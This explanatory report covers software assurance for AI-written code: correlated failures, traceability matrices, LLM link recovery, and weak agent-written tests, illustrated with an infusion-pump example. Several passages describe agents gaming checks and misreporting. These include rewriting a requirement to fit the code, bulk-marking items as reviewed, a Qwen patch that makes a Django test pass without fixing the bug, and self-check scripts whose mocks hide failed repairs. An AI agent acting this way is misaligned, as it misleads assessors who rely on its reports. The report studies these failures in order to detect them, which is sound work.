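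Littlewood and Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that must use different methods, such as different programming languages or testing techniques. As Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, explain, the variance is then replaced by a covariance, which measures whether the two methods find the same inputs hard:

P(both fail) = E[θ<sub>A</sub>] × E[θ<sub>B</sub>] + Cov(θ<sub>A</sub>, θ<sub>B</sub>)

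The covariance between two methods' failures can be negative. Suppose method A fails on 20% of the inputs in one half of the range and never in the other half, while method B does the opposite. Each fails on 10% of inputs overall, but they never fail together. Popov and Littlewood think a negative covariance is unlikely in practice. Even so, the model gives a reason to choose a checker whose weaknesses differ from the author's, which matters more than whether the checker and the author have had contact.

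### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program from the same specification. The program had to determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. The students worked separately, under instructions not to discuss the project with one another.

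The researchers accepted each program only after it passed 200 randomly generated tests. Every program got a different set, because a common set would have filtered out the same faults from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of another program that they had already tested heavily.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If their failures had been independent, their individual failure rates would imply only about 126 such inputs. Eight programs failed together on each of two inputs. One program from Virginia and one from Irvine failed together 325 times, compared with about two expected by chance.

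About half of the faults the researchers found involved two or more programs. For example, one task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. Some students checked only whether the angle at one of the points was zero, forgetting that it could also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed this on an incomplete understanding of geometry, since the specification was clear. They also suggested that shared faults might be more likely to survive testing. If so, the faults left in well-tested code would be the ones another author is most likely to repeat.

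The experiment covered a single problem, the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, and most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson wrote that the result might not extend to other programs, and that N-version programming could still be useful. Some of the method's supporters attacked the study anyway, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

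Cheap AI-written code has revived interest in the method. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have started generating many versions of a program from one specification. The 1986 experiment doesn't establish how strongly the errors of AI models are correlated, but it does show that anyone using the method needs to measure the correlation rather than assume the errors are independent.

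### Arguments with two legs

Safety engineers sometimes support one claim with two separate lines of argument, called legs. One leg might use testing and the other a mathematical proof that the code matches its specification. They hope that if one leg rests on a false assumption, the other will still hold.

Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004) give an example in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*. One leg of an argument gives 90% confidence in a claim if its assumption is true, and there is a 10% chance that the assumption is false. They cautiously treat the claim as false in that case, so the leg gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% confidence. More testing could strengthen the evidence, but it could never raise confidence above 90%, because it doesn't reduce the doubt about the assumption.

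With two such legs, the claim loses its support only if both assumptions are false. If the chance of this is *r*, confidence is 0.9 × (1 − *r*):

- If both assumptions fail together 1% of the time, as they would if they were independent, confidence is 89.1%.
- If they fail together 5% of the time, it is 85.5%.
- If they always fail together, *r* is 10% and confidence stays at 81%.

A different kind of evidence can help more. Bloomfield and Littlewood also combined a testing leg that gave 81% confidence with a proof leg that gave 90%, and got 98.1% when the two legs' assumptions were independent. But they doubted that real assumptions would be independent. For example, engineers who discovered that their tests didn't represent real use might also start to doubt that they had written the specification correctly.

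Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, built a more detailed model of testing combined with proof. The claim was that a system fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the occasions when it has to act. The testing leg of the argument depends on the test oracle being right, and the proof leg depends on the specification being right. In one example, each leg alone left 12% doubt about the claim, and together they left 4.5%. In another, proof alone left 12% and testing alone left 7.4%, but together they left 6.2%.

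Much of the difference came from whether the specification and the oracle were likely to be wrong together. In one calculation, the specification had a 20% chance of being wrong. The remaining doubt about the claim was 0.022% if the oracle was right whenever the specification was wrong, and 9.8% if the oracle was wrong every time too. The pump is an example of the second case, because the tests would pass and the code could also be proved to match the agent's version of the requirement.

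In the model, favourable test results can also reduce confidence. In an extreme example, 17,921 tests without a failure lowered confidence in the claim from 99.6% to 66.8%. The imagined expert had expected a correctly specified system to fail about once in 2,500 demands. That failure rate would satisfy the claim but produce about seven failures in a test of this length. Seeing none made the expert suspect that the oracle was missing failures, and the probability of a faulty oracle rose from 0.6% to 47%. An assessor could reasonably react in the same way to an agent that reports no failed tests over a long project.

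In another example, adding a successful proof to successful testing lowered confidence from 99.96% to 96.7%, even though either alone would have raised it. Littlewood and Wright found these cases by searching for unusual combinations of beliefs, and did not say whether real experts would hold them. The model also assumes that a wrong oracle or specification lets every system pass, which makes the effect stronger.

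One way to make the legs differ more is to apply them to different parts of a system. *The use of proof in diversity arguments* considers a reactor protection system like the one at Sizewell in England, which has a complex main system and a simple backup. Statistical evidence supports a claim about how often the main system fails. The backup may be simple enough for engineers to prove that it has no design faults.

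### Whether anyone can know these probabilities

An assessor rarely knows how many faults a set of tests would catch, or how often two mistakes would occur together. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software. Bloomfield and Littlewood's figures show that about 4,600 demands without a failure give 99% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. For a limit of one in a billion, the same calculation requires about 4.6 billion demands. Butler and Finelli add that experiments can't justify assuming independence at such low failure rates.

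Standards differ on how far to trust reliability figures. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes aviation guidance that omits methods for predicting reliability from development data because their results did not deserve confidence. IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but notes that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

The Eckhardt–Lee result is an average over all the programs that people might have written, and any particular pair could do much better or worse. Popov and Littlewood call the model "essentially a conceptual one" because its parameters are so hard to estimate. A figure such as 25% is also hard to apply to a single system, since the faults in one project may be easier or harder to catch than those in the study that produced the figure.

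Numbers can also give a false sense of precision. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Challenger disaster, in which managers relied on quantitative risk estimates while engineers had serious concerns about the shuttle's seals in cold weather. But they also cite the Bay of Pigs invasion, where decision-makers interpreted "fair chance" differently. They have abandoned one of their earlier formulas for most purposes. It multiplied the confidence in each part of an argument, so the result for a large safety case was always very low, almost regardless of how good the argument was.

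Others defend the use of numbers. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) argue in *Confidence* that proper risk assessment requires a quantitative measure of confidence in a claim. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) are more cautious in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, where they derive conservative claims from the limited beliefs an expert can state.

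The objection is convincing against treating 84% as the true probability that a particular requirement is met, but it has less force against comparisons and upper limits. An assessor who started at 50% instead of 80% would reach 57% after a pass from the 25% tests and 95% after a pass from the 95% tests. One who started at 95% would reach 96% and 99.7%. The 25% tests add little from each starting point. An assessor who can't rule out that one passing report in five is fabricated doesn't need an exact value of *q* to know that the ratio is at most 5.

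AI agents also make some of these probabilities easier to measure. Knight and Leveson needed 27 students to get 27 programs, but a developer can run the same agent thousands of times on tasks with known faults and count how often its tests miss those faults or its reports are false. These measured rates would still be averages over many outputs, and could be far too low for an unusually confusing requirement.

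## What a traceability matrix claims and which parts can be checked

An assessor who relies on a row of a traceability matrix accepts several claims. The infusion pump's row lists a requirement, a function, a test and the result "pass". A script can verify some of these claims, but others depend on what the requirement means.

| Claim | What a script can settle | What needs judgement | The pump's row |
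|---|---|---|---|
| The requirement exists and nobody has altered it | Whether the identifier exists and the text matches an approved copy | Whether the approved text asks for the right thing | Passes, because the agent misread the text but didn't change it |
| The code exists | Whether the named function is in the code | Nothing | Passes |
| The code implements the requirement | Very little | Whether the code does what the text asks | False, but no script detects it |
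| The test exercises the required behaviour | Whether the test runs the named function | Whether the assertion checks what the requirement asks for | The test runs the function, but the claim is false |
| The result belongs to this version | Whether the version identifiers match | Nothing, if the log is genuine | Passes |

The pump's row therefore passes every structural check. NASA expects two-way matrices to reduce the chance that engineers misinterpret requirements as they refine them. That requires someone to read and compare the entries within each row.

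Requirements tools already automate many of the structural checks. For example, Doorstop is an open-source tool that stores requirements as files alongside the code. According to Doorstop's *Integrity Checks*, it reports an error if a link points to an unknown identifier or if it can't find an external reference. It also calculates a fingerprint for each requirement, a short code that changes when the text does. According to Doorstop's *Item Reference*, the tool detects unreviewed edits by comparing the current fingerprint with the one stored at the last review.

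However, Doorstop has a command that marks all documents as reviewed, and another that clears warnings about links to changed items. An agent with permission to run commands could use both without anyone reading the text. The check is more reliable if the assessor keeps the approved text, or its fingerprint, somewhere the agent can't write to.

Judging whether code or a test matches a requirement is harder to automate. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) points out that earlier methods for linking requirements to tests assume the two share a vocabulary or that a program can learn the relationship from labelled examples. Neither assumption holds when the requirement is an informal prompt to a language model.

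### How a complete matrix can mislead

A link can point to the wrong code. In the eTour tourism system, according to Banerjee and colleagues, the file Tourist.java only displays a form, though a requirement about tourist data might seem to belong there. An agent can make the same kind of mistake when it reports where it made a fix. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that an incorrect link in TraceDev, their system for generating traced code, may lead its agents to make unnecessary changes.

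TraceDev's graph of links runs from requirements to designs to code and leaves out the tests. A team could add them by tagging each test with a requirement, but the tag could be wrong. For example, the pump's second test checks that the alarm stays silent when the line is clear. If the agent tagged it with the blocked-line requirement, the matrix would show two passing tests for that requirement instead of one. Even a correctly tagged test may be too weak to catch a fault.

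An agent can also make the matrix consistent by rewriting the requirement. Suppose the agent noticed that its pump code never stopped the motor and changed the requirement to "sound an alarm within 2 seconds". The requirement, code and test would then agree, and an assessor who saw only the new text would find nothing wrong.

Aviation rules allow developers to work back from code to requirements, for example when the original documents are missing or inadequate. Rierson's *Reverse Engineering* quotes DO-178C's definition of this process and notes that CAST-18, a paper by certification authorities, describes common problems with it. A requirement written from the code may include the code's faults.

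This matters more now that agents draft specifications. Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, interviewed 21 people who use written specifications to direct coding agents, and found that agents drafted most of the specifications. In one example from the study, the specification limits a login session to 30 minutes, but the code allows 60. The agent may have departed from the specification, or the team may have changed its mind and not updated the specification. An automatic comparison can find the mismatch but can't determine which number is right. Such comparisons can also be unreliable when agents run them. One participant's command for checking code against its specification worked about half the time.

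Agarwal and colleagues recommend that tools show a comparison of the old and new text whenever the acceptance criteria (the conditions that finished software has to meet) change. For the pump, a reviewer would then see "stop its motor" next to "sound an alarm".

A test result can also be out of date. If the agent edits a function after testing it, the matrix may still show the earlier pass. This is the easiest of these faults to prevent, because a script can compare the tested version with the delivered one, as long as the test runner logged which version it tested.

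### How accurately models recover links

An assessor who doubts the author's links can have someone else work them out again from the requirements and the code. Researchers call this link recovery. They score it against a set of known links, using three measures:

- Precision (*P*) is the share of proposed links that are correct.
- Recall (*R*) is the share of correct links that the method finds.
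- F2 combines the two and gives more weight to recall: F2 = 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*).

For example, eTour's requirement for leaving feedback on a site has six correct links. One method proposed eight files, four of them correct, so its precision was 50%, its recall 67% and its F2 62.5%. Researchers favour recall because an analyst can reject a wrong link more easily than find a missing one.

Banerjee and colleagues tested several methods on three Java systems. In each system, only about 1% to 5% of the possible pairs are correct links.

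| System | Requirements | Code files | Possible pairs | Correct links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eTour (tourism) | 58 | 116 | 6,728 | 308 |
| iTrust (healthcare) | 131 | 226 | 29,606 | 286 |
| Dronology (drones) | 57 | 184 | 10,488 | 393 |

A common approach is to search for the files most similar to a requirement, then ask a model about each one. The search in this study kept 20 files per requirement. Those files covered 80.5% of the correct links for eTour, 53.1% for iTrust and 44.8% for Dronology, an average of 59.5%. That is the highest average recall any model could reach with this search, because the model is only asked about the files the search kept.

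The researchers avoided this limit by giving the model each system's entire code. In TRACER, one agent proposes the links. CORRECTOR adds a second agent to criticise the proposals and a third to revise them. In DEBATER, one agent argues for links, another argues against them, and a third decides. Every agent ran on GPT-5. Some runs used a cautious prompt, and others used a broad prompt that told the model to prefer wrong links to missed ones.

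| Method | Prompt | Precision | Recall | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, then GPT-5 | Cautious | 43.6% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| TRACER | Cautious | 43.5% | 50.4% | 46.8% |
| TRACER | Broad | 17.8% | 80.9% | 46.3% |
| CORRECTOR | Broad | 26.9% | 66.5% | 49.4% |
| DEBATER | Cautious | 35.8% | 60.2% | 50.8% |
| DEBATER | Broad | 24.5% | 71.0% | 49.5% |

With the broad prompt, TRACER found about four fifths of the correct links, but more than four fifths of its proposals were wrong. For eTour, a reviewer would have to check 1,141 proposals to find 269 of the 308 correct links. DEBATER cut the proposals to 797 and still found 257 correct links.

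Accuracy also varied widely between requirements. One Dronology requirement, that each waypoint must have a longitude, latitude and altitude, links to 76 files. TRACER found two of them with the cautious prompt and 28 with the broad one.

GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and current models would probably do better, but a newer model doesn't necessarily improve both precision and recall. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 in the search method raised average precision from 27.8% to 43.6% but lowered recall from 51.0% to 42.3%.

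TRACER also relied on file names and comments, which can be wrong. Some of eTour's comments are poor translations from Italian. One describes a function as returning nothing when it finds a match, but the function returns nothing when there is no match. If an agent wrote the code, it probably wrote the names and comments too, so a recovery tool would rely partly on the agent's own description of the code. A requirement rewritten to match the code would be especially easy to link, because it would share the code's vocabulary.

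*R2Code* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores with a more structured method. A model divides each requirement into its intent, actions, conditions and outputs, and divides the code into corresponding parts. It scores how well each pair of parts matches and averages the scores. It then writes an explanation for the link, and a further step lowers the score if the explanation doesn't fit the requirement. Across five datasets, the average F1, which weights precision and recall equally, was 0.731, compared with 0.681 for the best alternative on each dataset. On iTrust, precision was 75.6% and recall was 70.5%.

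These figures aren't comparable with those for TRACER and DEBATER, because the version of iTrust used for R2Code has 1,156 correct links instead of 286. The paper also reports that R2Code found 1,156 correct links in iTrust, which would be a recall of 100%, so at least one of its figures must be wrong.

R2Code divides requirements into parts, which might expose the pump's fault, since stopping a motor and sounding an alarm are different actions. But the intent and conditions match well, so averaging could hide the mismatch in actions. The last step compares the explanation only with the requirement, so a misleading explanation of what the code does could pass.

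A more basic limit of link recovery is that it measures whether a method finds the relevant code, not whether that code is correct. The pump's blockage function is the right place to look for the response to a blocked line, so even a perfect recovery tool would probably confirm that part of the row.

### Comparing declared links with recovered ones

Recovery is still useful as a check on the author's matrix. The author declares links while building the software, and someone else can recover links later without seeing the matrix. A declared link that recovery misses may point to the wrong code or test, and the matrix may be incomplete if recovery finds a link the author left out. A reviewer can start with these disagreements.

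The train manufacturer Alstom tried this kind of comparison on railway signalling projects. In *LLM-based Coverage Analysis of Tests and Requirements*, Mariotti, Sarti and colleagues took tables of links that people had validated in past projects and asked a language model to judge every pair of requirement and test. One project had 66 requirements and 34 tests, or 2,244 pairs.

In the first run, the model accepted 65 of the 178 declared links and proposed 92 that were not in the table, so its recall was about 37% and its precision about 41%. The paper reports an accuracy of 90.9%, but this is misleading because most pairs are unrelated. A program that rejected every pair would have scored 92.1%. Adding examples to the prompt raised recall to about 60% but cut precision to about 21%.

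The study treated the validated tables as correct. If a table contained a wrong link and the model rejected it, the scoring would count the rejection as the model's mistake.

In these results, the model accepted 36.5% of the declared links and 4.5% of the other pairs, so its agreement has a likelihood ratio of about 8. As a rough estimate, an assessor who was 80% sure of a link would become 97% sure if the model agreed and 73% sure if it disagreed.

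The true value of agreement is probably much lower. Most of the other pairs are obviously unrelated, whereas a wrong link in an agent's matrix will usually look plausible. If the model accepted 30% of plausible but wrong links, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.2. It would be lower still if the model tended to misread requirements the same way as the author.

### Matrices computed by scripts

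Some developers don't let the model fill in the matrix. *DO-178C Traceability*, an article by the developer of the V-Model Extension Pack tool, describes a strict division of work in which the model writes the requirements, designs and test procedures and gives each an identifier. Scripts then search the documents for these identifiers, build the matrix, list any gaps and calculate the percentages. They also import results from a separate coverage tool. The developer has written 711 tests for the scripts.

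Generating the matrix with scripts guarantees that it matches the identifiers in the documents. The same files always produce the same matrix, so an assessor can rerun the scripts and compare the results. An agent can't claim that every requirement has a test when one has none, or mistype a percentage in a summary.

But the model still assigns an identifier to each test. If it tags a test with the wrong requirement, the scripts copy the mistake into the matrix. The article gives the example of a model that writes a limit of 250 milliseconds instead of 150. All the later documents could then be consistent with one another but wrong.

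The article relies on human reviewers to catch such errors, and argues that the model needs no formal qualification as an aviation tool because a person reviews everything it writes. This argument is convincing only if the review is thorough. Agarwal and colleagues found that most people who used specification tools read the specifications only partly or left the review to agents. One participant said of a thousand-line change, "I'm not reading it". The participants were not aviation engineers, who may review more carefully but would face the same volume of text.

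Scripts can also look for doubtful links. Cheng and colleagues had three models match sections between two versions of Automotive SPICE, a standard for assessing development processes in the car industry. Together the models found 79% of the correct matches. A script then compared the wording of each match with that of randomly chosen sections and removed matches that were not clearly closer. This raised the share of matches that were correct to 87%, but also removed a small number of correct ones.

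Two versions of one standard use similar words. The same filter would work less well between requirements and code, because many correctly linked pairs have few words in common. It also wouldn't catch the pump's error, because the function and the requirement both mention a blockage and a 2-second limit.

### Links built into the code

Matrices are expensive to maintain. *ReqToCode* cites a survey of 55 practitioners in which 80% named cost as the main barrier to traceability. It proposes making each link part of the source code, so that the compiler checks the link when it turns the code into a runnable program.

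The system reads the official list of requirements and generates a small piece of code for each one, called a "Traceable", which holds details such as the requirement's title and status. Developers refer to the Traceable in the code that implements the requirement and in the tests that verify it. If someone withdraws the requirement, the compiler shows warnings wherever the code refers to its Traceable. Once the system deletes the Traceable, the program won't compile until developers deal with those references.

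A link therefore can't point to a requirement that no longer exists, except during the delay before the system picks up changes to the list. A script can also count the references in any past version of the software, so an assessor gets an up-to-date matrix without extra paperwork.

A program still compiles after a requirement's wording changes, so the system compares dates to catch these changes. In the paper's example, someone changes a requirement on February 18 to cover a sensor's unit as well as its range, but the linked code last changed on January 29, so the system flags it for review. The system also flags code that has changed more recently than its requirement. Since one date is nearly always later than the other, a team would also need a record of what someone last reviewed, like Doorstop's stored fingerprints, to avoid many unhelpful warnings.

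The tool overwrites manual edits to the generated elements, which makes it harder for an agent to alter a requirement. But this protection depends on where the official requirements are stored. Ariadne, the working version of ReqToCode, can read them from a separate database or from text files. If the agent can edit those files, it can change the requirement at its source.

The compiler also can't detect inaccurate or missing references. The paper acknowledges that a developer could refer to a requirement in code that doesn't implement it, or implement a requirement without adding a reference. If the pump's function and tests all referred to the blocked-line requirement, the program would compile without a warning even if the function didn't implement it.

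The paper does not measure how many errors the method prevents, although its author uses Ariadne to trace Ariadne's own requirements. It suggests adding a language model to judge whether each declared link is plausible. This would be easier than recovering links from scratch, because the model would examine only the pairs that developers had declared. For the pump, the model would need to check whether the function stops the motor, because a check for whether it deals with blockages would pass.

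## Tests and coverage reports written by the author of the code

A row in a traceability matrix can name the right function and test and still give an assessor very little information. Its value depends on what the test compares the function's output with, which a coverage report doesn't record.

### One function, five tests

The function below limits how fast an infusion pump delivers a drug. If a nurse requests a rate above the limit, the function should return the limit. Because of a mistake in the fourth line, it returns the amount by which the request exceeds the limit.

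```python
def capped_rate(requested, limit):
    rate = requested
    if requested > limit:
        rate = requested - limit    # should be: rate = limit
    return rate
```

For a request of 12 and a limit of 10, the function returns 2, so the patient gets a fifth of the permitted maximum. Each of the five tests in the table calls the function once above the limit and once below it, and so achieves 100% statement, branch and MC/DC coverage.

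| What the test does | Result on the faulty code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Requests 12 and 8, asserts nothing | Pass | Only a crash could make it fail |
| Requests 12 and 8, expects 2 and 8 | Pass | The expected values come from the code |
| Requests 12 and 8, expects neither result to exceed 10 | Pass | This is true of 2 as well as of 10 |
| Requests 20 and 8, expects 10 and 8 | Pass | 20 − 10 happens to equal the limit |
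| Requests 12 and 8, expects 10 and 8 | Fail | The test catches the fault |

An author who runs the code and copies its output as the expected values will produce the second test. The third looks like a sensible safety check, and an assessor skimming the file might accept it. The fourth has the right expected values and misses the fault only because its input happens not to expose it.

*Covered Is Not Checked* (Rahman, Canbaz and Hossain, 2026) measured how common this problem is in 11 open-source Java projects. Its tool takes each branch outcome that the tests covered, forces the program to take the other branch, and reruns the tests that reached it. For 18% of the covered outcomes, no test detected the change.

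One of their examples is a method that decides whether two intervals touch without overlapping. Its test tries one touching pair and one overlapping pair. If the tool makes the program treat the overlapping pair as touching, a later condition still rejects it, so the answer stays the same and the test still passes. Adding a pair separated by a gap covers no new branch, but it exposes the change.

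The 18% somewhat overstates the problem. In a sample of 22 such outcomes, about a third of the changes didn't affect the program's results. But code that depended on the unnoticed outcomes was 12 to 55 percentage points more likely to have a separate fault that the tests missed. Rahman and colleagues used the projects' existing tests, so this weakness isn't specific to AI agents.

### Why certification starts from requirements

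Aviation certification reduces this risk by requiring engineers to work in a set order. Under DO-178C, they derive tests from the requirements and then measure how much of the code those tests ran. Someone has to explain any code that the tests didn't reach. The tests may not have reached it because the team missed a test or a requirement, left in code that nothing needs, or deliberately switched off a feature in this version.

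Suppose the pump's software also has a maintenance mode that doubles the rate, and no requirement mentions it. Tests derived from the requirements would never enter that mode, so the coverage report would show a gap and lead an engineer to the code. An agent told to reach 100% coverage could read the code, write a test that enters maintenance mode, and assert that the rate doubles. The report would then show no gap, even though the pump would still contain code that no requirement calls for.

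The rule also means that expected values come from the requirement, so a test of `capped_rate` would expect 10, not 2, for a request of 12.

### How a fault passes from code to tests

Coding agents often write code and then its tests in the same session. If the code is wrong, the mistake is in the model's context when it writes the tests. Konstantinou and colleagues measured how much this affects the tests.

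Five models attempted programming tasks from three public collections: HumanEval+ (164 Python problems), MBPP (974 introductory problems) and BigCodeBench (1,140 tasks that use real software libraries). Each model wrote ten solutions per task, and the researchers ran these against the collection's own tests. They kept only solutions that gave wrong answers without crashing, and discarded any that failed more than half of the tests because such faults are easy to find. If several solutions to a task remained, they kept the one that failed the fewest tests.

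The model then wrote tests in one of two main conditions. In the code-first condition, the request for tests followed its faulty solution in the same conversation. In the independent condition, it saw only the task description, in a new session. A fault counted as detected if a test failed on the faulty solution and passed on a correct one. The code-first tests detected about 14% of the faults on average, and the independent tests detected 25%.

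| Model | Extra faults detected by independent tests (percentage points) | Line coverage, code-first | Line coverage, independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.6 | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13.8 | 98.8% | 99.2% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 17.7 | 96.6% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.6 | 95.2% | 96.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.9 | 96.0% | 95.7% |

The difference in detection was statistically significant for every model. Line coverage was nearly the same in both conditions, so an assessor could not have told from a coverage report that one set of tests was much weaker.

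The researchers also tried new sessions that included the code. Average fault detection was 13.2 points lower when the model saw both the description and the code than when it saw only the description, and 15.1 points lower when it saw only the code. The description therefore added little once the model could see the code.

Different prompts didn't close the gap. The researchers asked models to summarise the code first, to reason step by step, or to check their own tests, and all three methods did worse than giving them the description alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 7,789 tests with self-checking and 4,374 with the description alone, but the larger set found fewer faults.

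The difference between the two percentages is more informative than either one alone, because both sets of tests were run against the same faults. Neither percentage shows how many faults an agent's tests would catch in a real project. The tasks are small, and the researchers chose faults that are hard to find, which lowers both percentages. Most of the models are smaller, cheaper versions, and stronger ones might do better in both conditions.

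The same effect appears with real bugs in large projects. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) used 318 methods from Defects4J, a collection of bugs and their repairs from open-source Java projects. They gave 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, either the faulty or the repaired version of each method and asked for tests. They ran every test on both versions. A "misguided" test passes on the faulty version and fails on the repaired one, while an "effective" test does the opposite.

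| Share of all tests | Written from faulty code | Written from repaired code |
|---|---|---|
| Misguided | 3.84% | 0.46% |
| Effective | 2.98% | 8.51% |

In one case, a method compares two pieces of text. It should treat "abc" as equal to "abc" even if Java stores one as a `String` and the other as a `StringBuilder`, but the faulty version returns false. A model given the faulty version wrote a test asserting that the method returns false. When given the repaired version, it wrote a test asserting that the method returns true.

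About 94% of tests that pass on faulty code also pass on the repaired code, usually because they don't touch the fault. These tests are correct but provide no evidence about the bug. The rest are misguided. They will fail when someone repairs the bug, and an agent told to keep all tests passing might then put the bug back.

Greater skill doesn't necessarily protect a model from this effect. The models that wrote the most effective tests from repaired code also tended to write the most misguided tests from faulty code. The correlation was 0.90 for the number of tests and 0.72 for their share of the total. This may be because a model that is good at working out what code does will also describe faulty behaviour accurately. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

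### What coverage and mutation scores can measure

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) also tested whether coverage predicts bug detection, in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*. They analysed 101,123 tests that the 11 models wrote for the 318 methods. Some models ran both with and without extended reasoning, which gave 13 settings.

When the models wrote tests from repaired code, settings with higher average branch coverage also detected more bugs (correlation 0.86). This resembles regression testing, where developers assume the current code is right and want tests that will catch later mistakes. When the models wrote tests from faulty code, coverage correlated weakly with bug detection in every comparison.

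Even for repaired code, the strong correlation held only when comparing different models. Among sets of tests from the same model, it was typically below 0.2. A company choosing between models could therefore learn something from their average coverage, but an assessor who has one agent's report on one project can infer much less from seeing 98% coverage rather than 90%.

Mutation testing is a more demanding measure. A tool makes small changes to the program, such as replacing a minus sign with a plus sign, and reruns the tests on each altered version, or "mutant". A mutant is "killed" if at least one test fails, and the mutation score is the share of mutants killed. A test with no assertions will score badly, because it fails only when a mutant crashes.

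However, the score is meaningful only if the original program is correct. Every test has to pass on the unaltered program, because otherwise a failure on a mutant wouldn't show that the test had detected the change. In the `capped_rate` example, the test that expects 10 for a request of 12 fails on the unaltered program, so the tool has to exclude it and keep the test that expects 2, which passes.

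If the tool now changes `requested - limit` to `requested + limit`, the function returns 22, the remaining test fails, and the tool counts a kill. If the tool replaced the faulty line with the correct one, the function would return 10, the test would fail again, and the tool would count another kill. That kill would raise the mutation score even though the test had rejected correct code. Zhao and colleagues therefore did not calculate mutation scores for tests written from faulty code.

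Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) show in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* that the expected values are a large part of the problem. A test triggers a fault if its input makes the faulty program give a different answer from the correct program. To detect the fault, the test must also have an assertion that fails on the wrong answer.

Researchers collected 6,066 faulty programs written by models and selected tests to maximise statement coverage, branch coverage or mutation score. The selected tests triggered 32.9%, 38.9% and 32.2% of the faults respectively, but detected only about 1% to 2%. The researchers had kept the hardest fault for each task, so these rates are lower than they would be for typical faults. But the gap between triggering and detection means that the tests often triggered wrong behaviour and still passed.

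### How code can make its own test pass

A test can also pass for the wrong reason even when its assertion is reasonable and someone else wrote it. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) traces an example in Django, a popular web framework.

Django's command-line tools print messages through a wrapper object. Programs often hold text in memory before sending it on, and a "flush" sends it immediately. In this bug, calling the wrapper's `flush` method didn't flush the underlying output, so a progress message could appear late.

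A small coding model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, left the wrapper's `flush` method as it was. Instead, it changed the `write` method so that every write also flushed the output. The project's official test then ran as follows:

1. The test replaces the real output with a stand-in that records whether anything has flushed it.
2. It writes "Working...". The altered `write` method flushes the stand-in, which records this.
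3. It calls the wrapper's `flush` method, but no flush reaches the stand-in.
4. It writes "OK", and the `write` method flushes the stand-in again.
5. It asserts that the stand-in has recorded a flush. The assertion is true because of steps 2 and 4, so the test passes.

The same test had failed before the patch, so its passing afterward looked like evidence of a repair. Another small model, Devstral Small 2, wrote a patch that made the `flush` method work properly and produced the same test results, so an assessor who saw only those results couldn't have told the two patches apart.

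Gao distinguished the Devstral and Qwen patches with a stricter test, which cleared the stand-in's record after the first write and then called `flush`. The Devstral patch passed and the Qwen patch failed. The Qwen patch also introduced a bug. The program now raised an error when it used an output object that could write but not flush, although such objects had worked before.

The official test had another weakness. When Gao deleted the line that calls `flush`, the test still passed with Django's official repair, apparently because Python flushes the output when it discards the wrapper, and the stand-in recorded that flush instead.

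This is a detailed study of one bug and two small models, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs. But it does show that a test by a different author may not be enough if the code under test produces the signal that the test checks. The pump's code, for example, could set the variable `motor_status` to "stopped" without sending the stop command. A test that reads the variable would then pass while the motor kept turning. The assessor would need to trace where the value comes from, or measure the motor itself.

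### Tests that use stand-ins

The stand-in in the Django test is a mock, a simple substitute for a component that would be slow or awkward to use in a test. Mocks are often necessary. For example, running a real pump motor after every code change would be impractical, so a test might use a mock motor that records the commands it receives.

Because the agent writes the mock from its own understanding of the component, the mock can contain the same mistakes as the code. Suppose the real motor controller ignores stop commands that don't include a channel number. If the agent doesn't know this, its code will omit the number, its mock will accept the command anyway, and the test will pass even though the real motor won't stop.

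Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, examined more than 1.2 million commits (recorded sets of changes) made in 2025 across 2,168 software projects. Among commits that changed test files, 36% of those by coding agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. Agents also changed test files more often, in 23% of their commits compared with 13% of other commits.

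The study identified mocks by looking for names such as "mock" or "stub" in the code, and did not measure whether they hid faults. It identified agents by the credits on each commit, so the comparison group may include AI-written code that nobody labelled. Agents may also work on different kinds of tasks than people do. The figures therefore show that agents add mocks more often, but not that they use too many.

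Gao gives five examples of stand-ins that did hide a failed repair. In each case, a coding agent had added a script to check its own repair. The script passed on the original faulty code, the official repair and the agent's unsuccessful patch, so its result could not show whether the bug was still there. One script loaded the real Django code, but a mock supplied the data, so the part of Django that needed repair never ran. An assessor can check for this problem by running the script on the original code, because a script that passes there cannot show that the bug was repaired.

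### How much it helps to work from the specification

AI agents do find real bugs. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) reports an experiment on 24 programming problems, each with a collection of solutions known to be wrong. The first 20 test inputs an agent produced for each problem exposed about 84% of the wrong solutions on average.

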